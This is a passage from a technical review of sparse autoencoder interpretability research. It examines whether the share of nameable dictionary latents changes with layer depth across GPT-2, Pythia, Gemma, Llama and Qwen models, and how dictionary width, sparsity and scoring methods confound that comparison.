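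Most of the other gaps are much less secure. In pairwise Fisher's exact tests at the 5% level, the three layers at 97% differ significantly from layers 7, 8 and 11, and layer 1 differs barely significantly from layer 8. The other 56 of the 66 pairs show no significant difference. With 66 comparisons, a few will reach significance by chance. After a Bonferroni correction for this, even the gap between 97% and 60% falls just short of significance.

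The raters could name 160 of 180 latents (89%) in layers 0 to 5 and 128 of 180 (71%) in layers 6 to 11. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 26. So the fall from the first half of the layers to the second is well supported for these dictionaries, but the changes within each half are not. The low point at layer 8 and the recovery at layers 9 and 10 could both be noise.

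The fall could be gradual or a single step after layer 4. Layers 0 to 4 average 91%, while layers 5 to 11 average 72% and show no clear trend among themselves. That looks like a step, but a split chosen after looking at the data usually looks sharper than it is. A steady decline of two or three percentage points per layer would fit about as well.

Growing abstraction may partly explain why the nameable share falls with depth, since Kissane and colleagues warn that their raters may have missed abstract latents. The share is 89% in layers 0 to 3, 77% in layers 4 to 9 and 72% in layers 10 and 11, but Krzyzanowski found the most abstract latents in layers 4 to 9. If abstraction were the whole explanation, the share should recover in the last two layers. No recovery appears, but with only 60 latents from those layers, a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

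The dictionaries also differ between layers. Those at layers 5 and 7 are twice as wide as the rest, and L0 ranges from 3 at layer 0 to 21 at layer 9. The trend could therefore be different in another set of dictionaries trained on the same model.

### Falling scores in two Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. They compared dictionary latents with directions from four simpler sources: the dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary independently. GPT-4 described each direction from five strongly activating fragments of text, and GPT-3.5 simulated its activations on five more strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

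Dictionary latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they were only slightly better than the other methods. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions on random fragments alone, all the scores dropped considerably, but the dictionaries still led most clearly in the early layers. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on testing with the strongest activations.

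A shrinking lead over other methods is weaker evidence than a falling share, because the lead can shrink when the dictionary's latents get harder to name or when the other methods' directions get easier to name.

Cunningham and colleagues offer several explanations. Dictionaries may work less well in later layers. Later latents may also be more complex, since they build on earlier ones, or they may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. Language models of the time were also poor at spotting patterns that involve the previous or next token instead of the current one. The first explanation would mean that the late dictionaries contain fewer meaningful latents, while under the others, the latents may have names that this procedure misses.

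Scoring only the more active latents can hide a change with depth, as results for the MLP sites show. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that had varying activations on fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. In some MLP dictionaries with twice as many latents as the MLP has neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, except in early layers, where a large fraction were active. A late-layer score can therefore describe a minority of the dictionary, while an early-layer score describes most of it.

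In the second Pythia study, He and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries on the attention outputs of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. They also trained a replacement for the attention block itself, which they call Lorsa. An attention block in this model has 12 heads, each of which writes a 64-dimensional vector. Lorsa has about 6,000 heads that each write along a single direction, and only 64 are active on a given token. A Lorsa head therefore resembles a latent, with one direction and one activation per token, but it also has an attention pattern, which shows the earlier tokens that its activation came from.

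The two methods gave similar scores. He and colleagues made 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, with 100 units from each method. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of them and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Scores for both methods fell in the deeper layers, so the fall is less likely to result from one particular way of splitting up attention, although both methods used the same model and the same kind of automated scoring.

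He et al. suggest two possible reasons why units in later layers seem less nameable. These units may respond to more unrelated things, which would mean the nameable share really does fall. Alternatively, the fall may only be apparent, because the language model that writes and tests the descriptions may be bad at patterns that depend on distant tokens.

Kissane's count bears on the second possibility because it used human raters, who could see which earlier tokens had contributed to each activation. The share of latents they could name still fell with depth at the same site in a model of similar size. A language model's trouble with distant tokens can't explain that result, though people may have a milder version of the same trouble. Together, the two studies make a fall at the attention output fairly credible for models of this size.

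Some units in the last layers of Pythia-160M are very easy to name. He et al. list a layer 11 head that responds when the previous token is "make", and a layer 10 head for years of birth and death. They chose these as examples of interpretable heads, so the examples don't show how common such heads are.

### A low start in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues found nearly the opposite for the early layers of a much larger model, Gemma 2 9B. In the 131,000-latent dictionaries on its residual stream, median fuzzing and detection scores are lowest in the earliest layers. After the first few layers, they stay roughly constant to the end of the model.

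The low nameable share at layer 0 is less surprising in the Gemma dictionaries than it would be in the GPT-2 dictionaries that Cho and colleagues studied, where layer 0 is close to a list of the vocabulary. The Gemma dictionaries take the residual stream as input after the first layer has added to it, so there is little reason to expect such an easily named list.

Among the latents that Paulo and colleagues display for a randomly chosen sentence, two from layer 0 illustrate low scores. One has a description that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", and scores 0.68 and 0.56. The other is described as responding to various nouns for sports, social groups and objects, and scores 0.70 and 0.57. Descriptions this broad fit a lot of text that doesn't activate the latent. A third latent from the same layer responds to adjectives for expertise,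 such as "skilled" and "knowledgeable", and scores 0.88 and 0.83. A layer 5 latent for feminine pronouns and nouns scores 0.95 and 0.88. Layer 0 evidently contains both low-scoring and high-scoring latents, but a handful of examples can't show the proportions.

The sample of about 300 latents per layer is ten times the size of Kissane's. The spread of fuzzing scores in these dictionaries suggests that each layer's median is accurate to within about 0.02, so the medians of two layers could differ by almost 0.03 by chance. The result described as "constant" is therefore still compatible with a small trend across layers.

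If the median fuzzing score is 0.76 in every layer, then half of each layer's latents score above 0.76, and the nameable share at that threshold is 50% throughout. At other thresholds, such as 0.9, the share could still rise or fall with depth. This would be easy to check with the raw scores. With 300 latents in each of two layers, a comparison of shares would detect a difference between 80% and 70% about four times in five.

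Kissane's count and the Gemma scores disagree mainly about the early layers, which come out best in GPT-2's attention outputs and worst in Gemma's residual stream. The GPT-2 shares have no clear trend from layer 5 onwards, and the Gemma scores are level after the first few layers. Cunningham's result is harder to reconcile with Gemma's, because it also comes from the residual stream and the dictionaries' advantage keeps shrinking to the end of the model. Cunningham's model, Pythia-70M, is much smaller, though, and has only six layers.

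Paulo and colleagues also used passages of just 32 tokens, which they expect to lower the scores of latents that depend on longer context. If such latents became much more common with depth, as He and colleagues suggest may happen in Pythia-160M, scores should fall in later layers, but the Gemma scores don't fall. Short passages alone therefore needn't produce a decline, though this isn't a clean test of the suggestion, because the residual stream contains much besides what attention has just written.

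### The peak in the middle, and what CE-Bench measures

*CE-Bench* uses pairs of contrasting short stories about the same subject instead of descriptions. For the subject "computer", one story features an immensely powerful machine and the other a device that can't add two numbers. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs, covering 1,000 subjects.

For each story, Gulko and colleagues average every latent's activation over all the tokens. Let $V_{1,i}$ and $V_{2,i}$ be the averages for latent $i$ on the two stories, and let $\bar I_i$ be the average of $V_{1,i} + V_{2,i}$ over all 5,000 pairs. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two main scores are

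$$\text{contrastive} = \max_i \left| V_{1,i} - V_{2,i} \right|, \qquad \text{independence} = \max_i \left| V_{1,i} + V_{2,i} - \bar I_i \right|.$$

The contrastive score is high if some latent distinguishes strongly between the two stories. The independence score is high if some latent responds very differently to this subject than to the average subject. The final score is their sum minus a quarter of a sparsity term.

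Suppose a dictionary has four latents, with average activations of (5, 2, 0, 1) on the first story and (1, 2, 0, 1) on the second. The differences are (4, 0, 0, 0), so the contrastive score is 4. The sums are (6, 4, 0, 2). If the averages over all pairs are (1, 4, 0, 2), the independence score is 5. Both scores come entirely from the first latent, so they would be the same whether the other three all had clear names or were all meaningless.

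The benchmark therefore cannot measure a nameable share. A dictionary with one excellent latent and thousands of useless ones can outscore a dictionary in which every latent is good. The winning latent may not even be nameable, since a latent that represents an arbitrary mixture of topics could also respond much more strongly to one story than to the other.

Gulko and colleagues chose the maximum because most latents hardly respond in the "computer" example, and an average would hide the few that do. They also compared the alternatives with scores from SAEBench, the benchmark that tests written descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the maximum, 0.58 for the mean, and only 0.19 for a count of latents more than one standard deviation from the mean. The count is the closest of the three to a share, but it would not give the nameable share, because a nameable latent may not respond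 to a particular text. A latent for DNA sequences, for example, should not respond to a story about computers.

The depth result comes from 16,000-latent dictionaries that Gulko and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Those at layers 10 and 15 scored highest. Some latents in the middle of this model probably respond especially strongly to what the stories are about, which fits the usual view that middle layers are abstract.

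Agreement with SAEBench doesn't validate the comparison between layers. Gulko and colleagues measured that agreement on 48 dictionaries, at least 46 of which read layer 12. A benchmark can rank dictionaries at one layer correctly and still score some layers higher than others for irrelevant reasons, such as the size of their activations. The rescaling step should guard against this, but its details are unclear. Rescaling a list to run from 0 to 1 would always make its maximum 1, but the "computer" example has scores of about 109 and 196.

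Evidence from Gemma 2 9B also counts against a general peak in the middle layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested written descriptions of the model's latents and got their lowest scores at layer 20, almost exactly halfway through.

### Newer dictionaries and larger models

Several collections of dictionaries now cover every layer of a model, which removes the main practical obstacle to a better count. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, covering three sites in every layer and including transcoders.

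The naming test for *Llama Scope* covered residual-stream layers 7, 15 and 23. At each layer, He and colleagues sampled 128 latents from a TopK dictionary and 128 from a standard one, for 768 in total. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly and rated the pattern from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The team also checked some latents by hand and found that about 10% were not interpretable.

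This implies a nameable share of about 90%, by a lenient standard. A latent with "a broad consistent theme" but no clear structure scores 2 and still counts as nameable, and the test excludes weaker activations. The figure also pools the three layers. If each layer supplied a third of the latents, the failure rate could be 10% at every layer, or 30% at one and zero at the other two. The sample excludes the first seven layers and the last eight, where most of the change appears in the other studies.

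*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports layer-by-layer reconstruction results for the Qwen3 models. It measures how much Qwen3-1.7B's predictions worsen when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, the dictionaries preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually improved from layer 5 to layer 27. The paper suggests that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily.

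A dictionary can reconstruct well without nameable latents, so this curve doesn't measure the nameable share. Still, the dip falls in roughly the same part of the model as the low naming scores in Gemma 2 9B, so it would be worth naming a sample of Qwen3 latents from layers 0 to 6 to see whether their naming scores are low too. The Qwen3 study also lists two recent collections, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, that would allow similar comparisons.

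Another recent design does away with separate dictionaries for each layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a single dictionary of 16,384 latents on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, they estimate how much each layer's state contributes to the prediction of the next token. The estimate is

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_l,$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and the gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in it. After rescaling the estimates, they train the dictionary on the state from the highest-scoring layer only.

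GPT-4o gave 100 of these latents an average rating of 4.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.15 for a TopK dictionary trained on layer 11 alone. Zeng and colleagues also report 5,319 "interpretable features", compared with 2,916 for the TopK dictionary. A latent qualifies if it has strong enough activations in at least four contexts, even if no one can describe what those contexts have in common, so these counts don't measure how many latents can be named.

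These comparisons are between methods rather than layers, but the design could help researchers study depth. Of the 100 latents that GPT-4o rated, 87 each drew all their training states from one layer. Researchers could therefore sort the latents by layer and compare nameable shares within a single dictionary, keeping width and training constant. Because each layer contributes only the states that matter most to a prediction, the results would not show what share of everything present at that layer has a name.

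The largest models with published dictionaries often have them for only one layer, so their nameable share can't be compared across depths. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, all on the residual stream at the middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find interesting, abstract latents there. OpenAI's 2024 dictionaries for GPT-4 also cover a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model, according to the comparison in *Llama Scope*.

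Smaller studies also often cover a single layer. Kissane and colleagues report a nameable share of 66% for Gemma 2B, but only at layer 6, and the 2026 census of concepts in Qwen3.5-9B covers only layer 21. Comparing these figures can't show the effect of depth, because the model, the dictionary and the standard for a good name differ too. The share of latents that are live can also vary greatly between dictionaries. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 65% in the largest.

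## How much of the difference between layers comes from the dictionary and the scoring?

The published depth curves reflect differences between dictionaries as well as between layers. If one layer's dictionary is wider than another's, or uses more latents per token, the two layers' scores can differ even when the model's own features are equally easy to name at both. The scoring procedure can also favour some layers over others. Paulo and colleagues varied several settings on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, and each change moved the median fuzzing score by a few hundredths.

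| Setting | From | To | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | About 16,000 latents | About 131,000 latents | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Passages shown to the describing model | 10 | 40 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Choice of those passages | Strongest activations only | All activation strengths | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Model that does the scoring | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.76 |

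A dictionary or scoring setting contributes to the difference between layers only if it varies from layer to layer or affects some layers more than others. The model that writes the descriptions could affect layers unevenly, because a weak model probably falls furthest behind a strong one on complicated latents. If latents become more complicated with depth, a weak model will exaggerate any fall in the nameable share.

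A better describer seems more likely to change simulation curves, such as the one for Pythia-70M, than fuzzing curves. People's descriptions of 100 latents scored clearly better than Llama 70B's on simulation (0.36 against 0.29) but no better on fuzzing (0.75 against 0.76). These scores aren't broken down by layer, so they can't be used to test whether better descriptions would change the differences between layers.

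### Width

Making the dictionaries eight times wider raises the median score by only 0.03, but even a gain that small can noticeably change the nameable share. At a threshold of 0.76, half of the latents in the wide dictionaries pass. The quartiles for the narrow ones are 0.63, 0.73 and 0.83, so about 42% of their latents pass. The difference is about eight percentage points, compared with the 18-point fall that Kissane and colleagues found between the two halves of GPT-2 Small. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the gain, because the wide dictionaries average slightly more active latents per token across the 42 layers (43, against 39 for the narrow ones). A likelier reason is that each latent in a wide dictionary can represent something more specific, which is easier to describe.

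If wider dictionaries score better, the layers that have them will look more nameable. In GPT-2 Small, the dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many latents as the rest. Without those two layers, 136 of 150 latents are nameable in the first half of the model (91%) and 107 of 150 in the second half (71%). This fall is slightly larger than the one with all layers included, so uneven width did not cause it.

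All the dictionaries behind the Gemma 2 9B curve have the same width, but that width may not suit every layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the problem as one of matching the number of latents to the number of concepts at a layer. A dictionary with too few latents misses some concepts or combines several in one latent, while one with too many has latents that go unused or duplicate each other. If later layers contain more concepts, a fixed width would produce a falling curve even if every concept were as easy to name at layer 40 as at layer 4.

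Measuring the gain from extra width at each layer separately would test this. A larger gain in late layers would suggest that the narrow dictionaries put those layers at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues report only the overall gain, but they have released descriptions for both widths at every layer of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, which provide much of the material for the test.

### Sparsity

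L0 also varies between layers, from 30 to 66 in the wide Gemma dictionaries and from 32 to 69 in the narrow ones. A dictionary with a high L0 is usually expected to be harder to name, because more of its activations are weak and incidental. If so, a layer with an unusually high L0 would score too low.

High L0 can't explain the low scores in Gemma's earliest layers. In the wide dictionaries that produced the curve, L0 is 30, 33 and 36 at layers 0, 1 and 2, and above 50 at every layer from 31 to 39. If a lower L0 raises scores, the early layers had an advantage and still scored lowest. The narrow dictionaries would be more ambiguous, because their L0 is 69 and 67 at layers 1 and 2, nearly twice that of most later layers.

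The later part of the Gemma curve also suggests that differences of this size have little effect. In the wide dictionaries, L0 jumps from 32 at layer 23 to 55 at layer 24, returns to 32 at layer 26, and rises from 32 to 52 between layers 30 and 31. Paulo and colleagues describe the scores as constant across these layers, so any effect of the jumps on the median must have been small, probably no more than the sampling error of two or three hundredths.

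Zhang and Wang found a similarly weak relationship across many more dictionaries. They grouped dictionaries that shared the same source, design and width, then correlated the number of active latents with a naming score within each of the 88 groups. The correlation was negative in 53 groups and positive in 35. Only three of the 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance. Many of the groups contain only three to six dictionaries, though, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

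Differences in sparsity could affect the GPT-2 Small count more, because L0 rises sevenfold, from 3 at layer 0 to 21 at layer 9, a wider range than in any comparison within the Gemma dictionaries. Layer 9's share of nameable latents is 77%, above the average for the second half of the model, which is evidence against sparsity as the main cause of the fall. Some of the fall could still come from sparsity, and only new dictionaries with matched L0 could show how much.

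Sparsity has a clearer effect on the latents that fire most often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, but become more interpretable as the dictionary gets sparser. A 131,000-latent dictionary has fewer than 80 of these latents (less than 0.06%). A random sample of 300 will usually contain none, so they hardly affect an unweighted share. They matter much more in a frequency-weighted share, because 70 of them would make up at least seven of the about 50 latents active on a typical token.

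### Rarely active latents

Naming tests also leave out latents that seldom fire. In the wide Gemma dictionaries, an average of 30% of the latents at each layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, including the 15% that never fired. In the narrow dictionaries, only about 10% fired that rarely. Paulo and colleagues mention an explicit cut-off of 200 activations only for their intervention tests, but their fuzzing and detection tests also exclude rare latents, because each latent needs 100 activating passages for the scoring and 40 for the description. A latent that fires 50 times in the whole corpus has too few.

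The missing latents make the true share of nameable latents quite uncertain. Latents that fire only rarely make up 15% of the dictionary, or about 18% of the latents that fire at all. If half of the other live latents pass the test, the true share among live latents could be from 41%, if none of the rare ones can be named, to 59%, if all of them can.

Leaving out rare latents can distort a depth curve if some layers lose a larger fraction of their latents than others. For example, if 60% of common latents and 20% of rare ones are nameable, and rare ones make up a tenth of the live latents at one layer and half at another, the true shares are 56% and 40%. A test limited to common latents would give 60% for both. Paulo and colleagues report the fraction lost for Gemma only as an average across layers. It can change a great deal with depth, since in the Pythia MLP dictionaries many more latents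 were active enough to score in early layers than in late ones.

The fraction of latents that fired fewer than 200 times also depended on the choice of text. It fell from 30% to 15% on a corpus closer to the dictionaries' training data. Many latents that seem rare may therefore only be specialised in text that the test corpus lacks. These could be quite easy to name, so it would be wrong to count every missing latent as a failure.

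### Latents that need a long passage

The 32-token excerpts used to test the Gemma latents could lower the scores of any layer where many latents depend on longer context. Paulo and colleagues tried excerpts of different lengths and found no significant change in the scores, so a large effect on the overall median is unlikely. But they pooled the layers, so they could have missed an effect confined to a few of them.

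The length of text the model reads also matters. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma on stretches of 256 tokens, although the dictionaries had been trained on stretches of 1,024. With longer stretches, the fraction of latents that never fired fell from 15% to 5%. The latents that fired only in the longer stretches, about a tenth of the dictionary, may depend on distant text.

The two lengths could shift a depth curve in opposite directions if long-range latents are more common in late layers. Some of these latents would fire in the test but look meaningless in a short excerpt, which would lower the late layers' scores. Others would never fire in a 256-token stretch and so would drop out of the sample, which would raise the late layers' scores if those latents are hard to name. The two effects could cancel and leave the curve flat.

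### Scores from an untrained model

A good name for a latent doesn't guarantee that the model learned anything to produce it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training dictionaries on models with random weights. They used the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

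- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained matrices for reading and predicting tokens left in place;
- the model as it was before its training began;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

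The dictionaries were all TopK with 32 active latents per token, so L0 did not differ between layers. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents sampled from each dictionary and scored them by fuzzing. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, and guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, where Heap and colleagues tested every fourth layer, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised models is larger at smaller model sizes. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The similarity between trained and randomised models also held in a subset of experiments with ten times as much training text.

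Random weights can produce nameable latents because the input text already has a structure that a dictionary can find. Suppose each input vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions out of many. Writing the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$ and their mostly zero strengths as $z$, multiplication by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions change but the strengths don't, so a dictionary may still recover the strengths. If one entry of $z$ stands for the word "Manhattan", a latent deep inside a random model can still detect that word. Real models also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random MLP can preserve this sparse structure or even strengthen it, but they did not determine which effect dominates in random transformers.

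The names that fit the random models' latents tend to be simpler. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the fraction of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A latent that fires only on "Manhattan" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rises with depth, as it should if later latents depend less on particular words. In the randomised models it is usually lower and doesn't rise in the same way.

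A fuzzing score can therefore stay level while the latents change from word detectors into something more abstract. The flat part of the Gemma 2 9B curve might include such a change. The curves from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M are probably less affected, since Heap and colleagues found the clearest separation between trained and random models at small sizes. Subtracting the random model's score still wouldn't isolate learned computation, because two models can have equal scores and quite different latents. Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries fail to capture what training adds.

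The random models also make the effect of dictionary width harder to interpret. Scores rose with model size in all versions, including the randomised ones, except the control. Larger models also had wider dictionaries, because each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in wider dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to classify. If so, a wider dictionary can score better without showing more of what the model has learned.

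When Paulo and colleagues applied a random, untrained dictionary to a trained model, its latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, and three quarters of them scored 0.60 or less. The median for trained dictionaries was 0.76. So a high score depends on training the dictionary, but in large models it doesn't seem to depend on training the model. Paulo and colleagues report the 0.55 as a single figure, so we can't tell whether this baseline rises or falls with depth.

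### Polysemantic latents that pass ordinary tests

A latent can also score well on fuzzing when its description is wrong about what activates it most, because fuzzing, like detection, only tests whether the latent is active. Zhang and Wang propose a test that also depends on how strongly the latent fires. The scoring model reads a description and three examples, one each with high, medium and low activation, and has to rank the examples by activation, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

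They checked the ranking test on 80 artificial latents with known behaviour. For each latent, they wrote a correct description and a false one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while tests in the style of fuzzing and detection did so for at most 22. So when a latent responds strongly to one thing and more weakly to another, a description that swaps the two can still pass an ordinary test.

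Zhang and Wang use this test within a broader framework, in which a good dictionary should supply "atomic interpretable units". Each latent should stand for one concept and each concept should have one latent. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts, contain no dead latents and use few latents on any input. An average over latents can hide failures of this kind if they occur mainly in the latents that do most of the work. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

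$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right].$$

Across more than 600 dictionaries and over 28,000 latents, the most dominant quarter of latents had an average ranking accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap remained among latents that fire equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain it. On two dictionaries chosen because the ranking test showed a large gap (9.5 and 11.8 percentage points), an ordinary active-or-inactive test showed practically none.

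The gap is not consistent across dictionaries and models. Two of the seven dictionary designs showed no significant gap, perhaps because their L0 was very high. Three quarters of the dictionaries tested on Gemma 2 9B had a gap in the expected direction, but on three Qwen3 models the proportion was only 42% to 50%, about chance. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which models write and judge the descriptions. On the same six dictionaries, it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points across four combinations of two language models. So ordinary tests can miss polysemanticity in dominant latents, but it is uncertain how much they miss in a typical dictionary.

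Dominant latents are also more likely to have near-duplicates, each of which counts separately toward the nameable share. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their directions are similar, and adding either direction to the residual stream makes the word "aim" more likely in suitable sentences. Both latents have a clear name, though they may be two pieces of one unit. If such splitting is more common at some depths, it will inflate the nameable share there.

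Zhang and Wang don't report ranking accuracy by layer, so their results don't show whether hidden polysemanticity grows with depth. Their collection could be used to test this, since it includes 96 dictionaries covering all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small at four points in each layer.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The simplest improvement is to compare layers using the same dictionary design, width and L0. This is easy with TopK dictionaries, because their L0 is fixed in advance. Zhang and Wang's collection already includes TopK dictionaries for layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, in three widths and at six sparsity levels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries at several sparsity levels for layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, so these can also be compared at a common L0.

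A layer that represents more things at once needs more active latents, so comparing layers at equal L0 could give that layer a worse reconstruction. A second comparison at equal reconstruction error would guard against this. If the curve falls in both comparisons, the dictionary's sparsity is unlikely to explain the fall.

The test should also use the same corpus at every layer, run the model on passages as long as those used in training, and show the describer both short and long excerpts. Each layer's result should include the fraction of live latents that were too rare to score, along with upper and lower limits on the nameable share like those for Gemma above. Sampling frequent and rare latents separately would narrow these limits. Near-duplicate latents should count once, at least in a second version of the result.

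Each layer also needs its own baselines, an untrained dictionary on the trained model and a trained dictionary on a randomised model. The randomised model would show how much of the difference between layers arises without the model learning anything. Token entropy would help separate latents that detect particular words from more abstract latents with equal scores.

Such a comparison needs larger samples than the existing studies have used. To ask whether the gap between trained and random models changes from one layer to another, a researcher has to estimate four shares. If each is near 50% and comes from $n$ latents, the 95% margin of error on the change is about

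$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is 20 percentage points with the 100 latents per dictionary that Heap and colleagues used, and 11 with 300. Detecting a change of 10 points four times in five would take about 800 latents per dictionary, or about 67,000 for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and a randomised copy. Fuzzing them would cost about $450 at the $676 per 100,000 latents that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B. Training the extra dictionaries would probably cost far more than scoring them.

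## Are late-layer latents easier to name by their effect on the output?

Some late latents may look unnameable only because researchers describe them by the text that activates them. If a latent's main role is to make certain next tokens more likely, it will fire wherever those tokens would fit, and those contexts can be hard to summarise. Cunningham and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason why scores fall in late layers.

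One latent in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on the word "the", especially in materials science writing. The latent also makes tokens such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely, which would explain this odd category, because those words naturally follow "the" in a physics paper.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When it is active, the model tends to produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, well below the median of 0.74 for these dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues call a latent an output latent if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. They argue that such latents are easier to describe by their effect than by their triggers. Describing what triggers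 a latent requires approximating all the computation that leads up to it, which may be very hard in a capable model, while its effect on the output may stay simple.

### Intervention scoring

To test descriptions of effects, Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring. For each latent, the procedure is as follows:

1. They sample 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the latent, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token where the latent fires.
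2. On ten of the passages, they add the latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. Llama 3.1 8B turns these lists into a short description, such as "numbers".
3. On the other 30, Gemma continues the passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent's direction added at the last token and at every new one.
4. Another copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads the resulting text, followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers record how probable the model finds the description as the end of that sentence.

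The score is the average gain in the description's log-probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a passage, $z$ is the description, $G(x)$ is the distribution of normal continuations and $G_I(x)$ is the distribution with the latent altered. As an invented example, suppose the log-probability of "reputation" averages −9 after normal text and −6 after altered text. The score is 3, which means that the altered text makes the description about 20 times likelier ($e^3 \approx 20$).

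A strong enough push would make almost any latent look nameable, because the model would produce the same few tokens whatever the passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

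$\sigma$ is zero if the push leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of the push is tuned for each latent to bring $\sigma$ within 10% of a chosen target.

In Gemma 2 9B, average intervention scores rise in later layers. The procedure cannot describe the effects of latents from a random, untrained dictionary, even in late layers. At layer 32, intervention scores have a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that are harder to describe by their triggers tend to be a little easier to describe by their effects.

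This is weak evidence that some low-scoring latents are output latents. The correlation is slight and nearly disappears at layer 41, the last layer, where output latents should be most common. Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. Fuzzing scores in these dictionaries also stay level after the first few layers, so this model has no late drop for output latents to explain. At most, output latents could make the true share of nameable latents in late layers higher than fuzzing scores suggest. Intervention scores don't show how much higher, because no threshold separates a nameable effect from an unnameable one.

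### Descriptions based on promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two cheaper ways to describe a latent by its effect. One, called VocabProj, multiplies the latent's direction $d$ by the matrix that converts the residual stream into next-token scores:

$$w = \text{norm}(d)\,W_U.$$

The latent directly promotes the tokens with the largest entries in $w$ and suppresses those with the smallest. The other method, TokenChange, holds the latent at a high activation on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. For both methods, GPT-4o mini describes the latent from the tokens alone, without being given text that activates it.

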